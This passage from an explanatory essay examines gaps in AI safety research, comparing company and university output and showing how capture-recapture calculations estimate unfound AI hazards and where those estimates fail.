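Comparing companies with universities is more informative, because the same searches applied to both. When the team divided credit by authors' institutions, the companies produced about 30% of all the papers, 13% of those on misinformation, 15% of those on medicine, 27% of those on behaviour such as persuasion and sycophancy, and 46% of those on accuracy. The companies therefore neglected some of these areas relative to universities, but not all. The numbers are small, with only six company papers on behaviour.

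Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a focus on existential risk. Their counts fit that explanation, but they also fit the simpler one that companies study their products after release and keep the findings private. Google DeepMind's published output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and Strauss and colleagues suggest that the company may have held back papers for competitive reasons. Unpublished work could make a company safer, but outsiders can't check it or learn from it.

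The papers also can't show how much research each area deserves. Strauss and colleagues point to lawsuits and risks that the companies themselves have named, which are good reasons to think 4% is too low. But they don't estimate how much harm each area causes, so their figures can't be used to compare research with harm. The count ends in March 2025, so it can't show whether research has kept up with the spread of AI agents since then.

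### Estimating what nobody found

Biologists can estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and catching a second batch. If half of the second batch have marks, the first catch probably contained about half of the fish in the lake. Software engineers have used this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many faults remain in a program after several people have inspected it.

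The same calculation works for two teams listing the hazards of an AI model:

estimated total = (hazards on the first list × hazards on the second list) / hazards on both

Suppose the first team lists 30 hazards, the second lists 24, and 18 appear on both lists. The first team found 18 of the second team's 24, or 75%. If it also found 75% of all hazards, there are 40 in total. The two teams together found 36 different hazards, so about four remain unfound.

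The estimate of four remaining hazards is rough. A standard calculation of the uncertainty puts the total between about 34 and 45, and the teams have already found 36, so anywhere from none to about nine may remain. The estimate also depends on deciding when two entries describe the same hazard. If a stricter reader counted only 15 matches, the teams would have found 39 hazards out of an estimated 48, leaving nine.

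The most important assumption is that the teams search independently. If they think alike, they will list many of the same hazards, and the calculation will treat this as a sign that few are left:

| Hazards on both lists | Different hazards found | Estimated total | Estimated number not found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 48 | 120 | 72 |
| 18 | 36 | 40 | 4 |
| 23 | 31 | 31 | 0 |

The teams in the last row might have missed nine or more hazards because they had the same training and looked in the same places, even though the calculation suggests they found everything. The first row could overstate how many hazards remain. If one team studied only hardware and the other mostly software, their findings would overlap little even if their searches were nearly complete.

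Independent teams can also underestimate the number of hazards if some are much harder to find than others. Suppose there are 40 hazards, 20 obvious and 20 obscure, and each team has a 95% chance of finding each obvious one and a 20% chance of finding each obscure one. On average, two teams will list 23 each, with about 19 in common, which gives an estimated total of about 28. Together they will have found about 27, so the estimate implies that they missed only one hazard instead of about 13.

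With a third team, analysts can estimate how much each pair of teams tends to find the same hazards, but they still have to assume something about hazards that all three overlook. The third team would be most useful if it ran on another company's model, since copies of one model tend to make the same errors.

A laboratory could check a team's search more directly by secretly planting faults in a test model. If the team found 15 of 20 planted faults, its success rate would be 75%, and its list of 30 real hazards would again suggest a total of 40. This doesn't require a second team, but it works only if the planted faults are about as hard to find as the real ones, and people can plant only the kinds of fault they have thought of.

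### Choosing what to compare research with

Each of these methods needs something to compare the existing research with. The ratio uses an estimate of harm, and a map uses a grid. Capture-recapture uses a calculated total, which depends on the choice of searchers and the assumption that they are independent. Calculation can't show whether the basis for comparison is right, because that depends on what people value and what they know to look for.

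People can still test how much a conclusion depends on the choice. Suppose a laboratory has done 100 safety studies, and asks its security staff and its customer support staff to estimate how much of the likely harm will come from each kind of use:

| Kind of use | Studies | Share of harm, security staff | Share of harm, support staff | Ratio, security staff | Ratio, support staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
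| Short conversations | 70 | 10% | 60% | 7.0 | 1.2 |
| Help with coding | 25 | 40% | 10% | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| Long unattended tasks | 5 | 50% | 30% | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The two groups disagree widely about harm, and so about whether the laboratory has neglected coding. But long unattended tasks count as neglected whichever group is right. They would stop counting as neglected only if they caused less than 5% of the harm. The laboratory could reasonably start more studies of them without first settling the disagreement.
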